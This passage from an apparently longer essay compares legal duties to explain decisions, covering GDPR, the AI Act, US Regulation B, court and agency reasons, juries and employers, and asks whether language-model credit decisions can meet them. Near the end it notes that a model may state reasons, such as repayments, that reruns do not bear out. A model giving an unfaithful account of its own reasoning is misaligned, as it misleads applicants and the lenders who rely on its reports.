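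It is less clear when people can start using this right. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that the AI Omnibus, an amending law from July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For systems in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading, it has applied since August 2026. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that the Omnibus did not change it. The applicant has the better textual argument, but a court may have to decide.

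### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments, a lender that refuses a consumer must send either the specific reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

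The lender must state the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The comments give the age of the applicant's car as an example.

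The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

For scoring systems, the comments describe two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. Both find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, but one uses the average for applicants who just passed and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose Dana applied to an American bank and scored 5 points for her repayments and 4 for her time in the job:

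| | Repayments | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's points | 5 | 4 |
| Average for applicants who just passed | 13 | 15 |
| Dana's shortfall | 8 | 11 |
| Average for all applicants | 19 | 14 |
| Dana's shortfall | 14 | 10 |

The main reason for her refusal is her time in the job under the first method and her repayments under the second. The regulation accepts either baseline. A bank could avoid the problem here by listing both factors, but with a dozen factors, the two methods could produce different lists. Attribution scores for neurons depend on a baseline in the same way.

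The same duty applies to human decisions. If a loan officer decides, the reasons have to relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer "actually reviewed". If a lender uses both a scoring system and an officer, the reasons have to come from the stage at which the applicant failed, or from both stages if both contributed to the refusal.

### What happened to the circular on complex algorithms

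CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender could not use a complex algorithm if doing so left the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons. CFPB Circular 2023-03 added that lenders using AI could not tick reasons on the bureau's sample form if those were not the real ones.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation.

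The duty they interpreted is still in force. The bureau amended Regulation B effective 21 July 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires lenders to disclose the factors actually scored, with no exception for complex models. A lender that cannot identify those factors therefore has the same legal problem as before, but less guidance about how the bureau will treat it.

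One of the changes does make explanations less useful. It removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that was neutral on its face but put a protected group at a disadvantage. If an American bank told Dana that her grammar had counted against her, she would now find it harder to challenge the bank on that basis under the regulation, unless she could show that the bank had meant to discriminate.

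### What judges, officials, juries and employers owe

The duties of human decision-makers differ by country and role. English judges have a general duty to explain why one side won. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the buyers of a flat sued over a valuation, and the two sides' experts disagreed about its condition. The trial judge said little more than that he preferred the defendants' expert. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, because without reasons nobody could tell whether he had made a mistake.

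A judge's reasons must address the main points in dispute and support the result. An appeal court examines those reasons but does not normally ask what went on in the judge's mind. If the judge preferred one expert witness partly because that expert spoke last, much as shoppers in one study preferred the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, a well-argued judgment would not show it.

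In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency that refuses a written request to briefly state its grounds, unless they are obvious. Courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave and don't question officials about their thinking. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was a rare exception. The Commerce Secretary said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had decided to add the question long before, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back to his department.

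Juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts. In England, a juror who reveals what the jury discussed usually commits a crime. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed a jury's unexplained conviction of a man for murdering a leading politician. The jury had answered 32 yes-or-no questions, only four of them about him. The court held that jurors need not give reasons, but that a defendant must be able to understand the verdict, for instance from precise questions or the judge's instructions. These questions were too vague, so the trial had been unfair. Even when a trial meets this standard, the defendant does not learn from it what persuaded any juror.

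Private employers often don't have to explain why they rejected an applicant. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer in Germany applied twice for the same kind of job and was rejected both times without an interview or a reason. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to find out why, or whether someone else had got the job. But a court could count the employer's complete silence as one factor in deciding whether to presume discrimination.

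Under the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, a dismissed employee with enough service can request written reasons, and a tribunal can award compensation if these are "inadequate or untrue". The employer therefore has to give its real reason, but a tribunal considers whether that reason was good enough only in a separate claim for unfair dismissal.

### The duties side by side

| Decision | Who owes the explanation | To whom | Of what | Must it match the real cause? |
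|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decision (GDPR) | The controller | The person whose data it used, on request | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Yes |
| Decision based on a listed high-risk AI system (AI Act) | The organisation using the system | The person adversely affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly |
| Refusal of consumer credit (US) | The lender | The applicant | The principal reasons | Yes, for people and machines |
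| Court judgment (England) | The judge | The parties | Why one side won on the main issues | Reasons must support the result, but courts rarely look for hidden causes |
| Refusal of a request by a federal agency (US) | The agency | The person who made the request | Brief grounds | Yes in principle, but courts seldom look behind the grounds |
| Jury verdict (England) | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | No |
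| Rejection of a job applicant (EU, *Meister*) | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| Dismissal (UK) | The employer | An employee with enough service, on request | The reasons for dismissal | Yes |

Two of these duties are especially hard to meet with a language model. The GDPR requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, in terms an ordinary person can understand. Regulation B requires less detail, but the lender may not omit a principal reason for the decision.

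### Could a language model's decision meet the strictest duties?

Most methods for explaining language models fail one half of the GDPR's test. Scores for neurons or weights come from the model's actual computation, but CK would find them no more useful than the formula. The model's own account of its reasons is easy to read, but a bank that passed it on without checking would not know whether it described what the model had done.

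Attribution graphs come closest to describing a procedure, but they take hours to interpret, and most attempts do not give a satisfying account. A bank could not give every applicant it refused an explanation based on one and be confident that the explanation was correct.

The Court of Justice of the EU suggested explaining what would have changed the result. This is much more practical, because the bank only has to run the model again. The model had refused Dana's original file in 140 of 200 runs and the version with corrected grammar in 110. If the bank now lowers only her repayments, from 45 to 30 per cent of her income, and gets 136 refusals, the drop from 140 could easily be due to chance. The bank should not then tell her that her repayments were the main reason, even if the model wrote that they were.

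Regulation B's ban on omitting a principal reason is harder to satisfy. Suppose the bank removes her letter altogether and the refusal rate falls from 70 to 30 per cent. Correcting the grammar had lowered it only to 55 per cent, so something else about the letter probably matters, unless the model simply treats a file without a letter differently. The bank could test the letter's length, its tone or a mention of night shifts, but it can test only what it thinks of. It cannot test every possible change, because there are about $2\times10^{90}$ ways to delete words from a 300-word letter.

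A scoring system has a fixed list of factors, so a lender can calculate which ones lowered an applicant's score most. A model that reads free text has no such list, so even if the lender establishes through repeated runs that a particular factor mattered, an untested factor may have mattered more.

Randomness also complicates the explanation. If the model refuses the same file 70 per cent of the time, Dana might have got the loan on another run, and an account of the procedure actually applied would arguably have to include this. The bank could avoid the problem by removing the randomness from the model's choice of tokens, but small changes of wording might still change the result.

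No current method lets a lender reliably meet both duties when a language model makes the decision from free text. A lender can meet them by using the model only to extract figures and then deciding with a points rule, because it can then tell Dana which factors lowered her score and what would have changed the result.

### A higher standard or a different one?

On paper, US credit law requires the same explanation whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision, and it must give the factors that actually counted. The officer usually meets this duty by reporting what he remembers weighing, which people can often do fairly well. But neither he nor anyone else may know whether Dana's clothes affected him, and the comment on human decisions refers only to factors in her record.

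For many private decisions, EU law sets a higher standard for machines than for people. If a shop manager had looked at CK's file and refused her the contract, she could have asked for her personal data but would have had no right under Article 15(1)(h) to an explanation of his reasoning. The same is true of a job applicant whom a manager rejects without using AI, as *Meister* illustrates.

Judges and officials have to justify their decisions under the law, in a form that someone can challenge. Even a perfect account of what caused a decision would not be enough. If a judge truthfully wrote that he had preferred one expert's evidence because he found that expert more likeable, he would have explained his decision, but he would also have given the losing side a strong ground for appeal. Similarly, an automated refusal of a public benefit would need a lawful basis as well as an accurate description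 of how the system works.

Courts and tribunals sometimes look for causes of a decision that the decision-maker is unaware of. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that an employer can discriminate on racial grounds without being conscious of it. Tribunals infer such a motive from the circumstances, including how the employer treated other people, without expecting the employer to admit it.

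The EU's rules also give companies a reason to involve a person. If an officer at Dana's bank genuinely uses his own judgement to make the final decision, the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions may no longer apply. She might still have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, but only of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. The officer's judgement might improve the decision, but it would also add a step that nobody can rerun.
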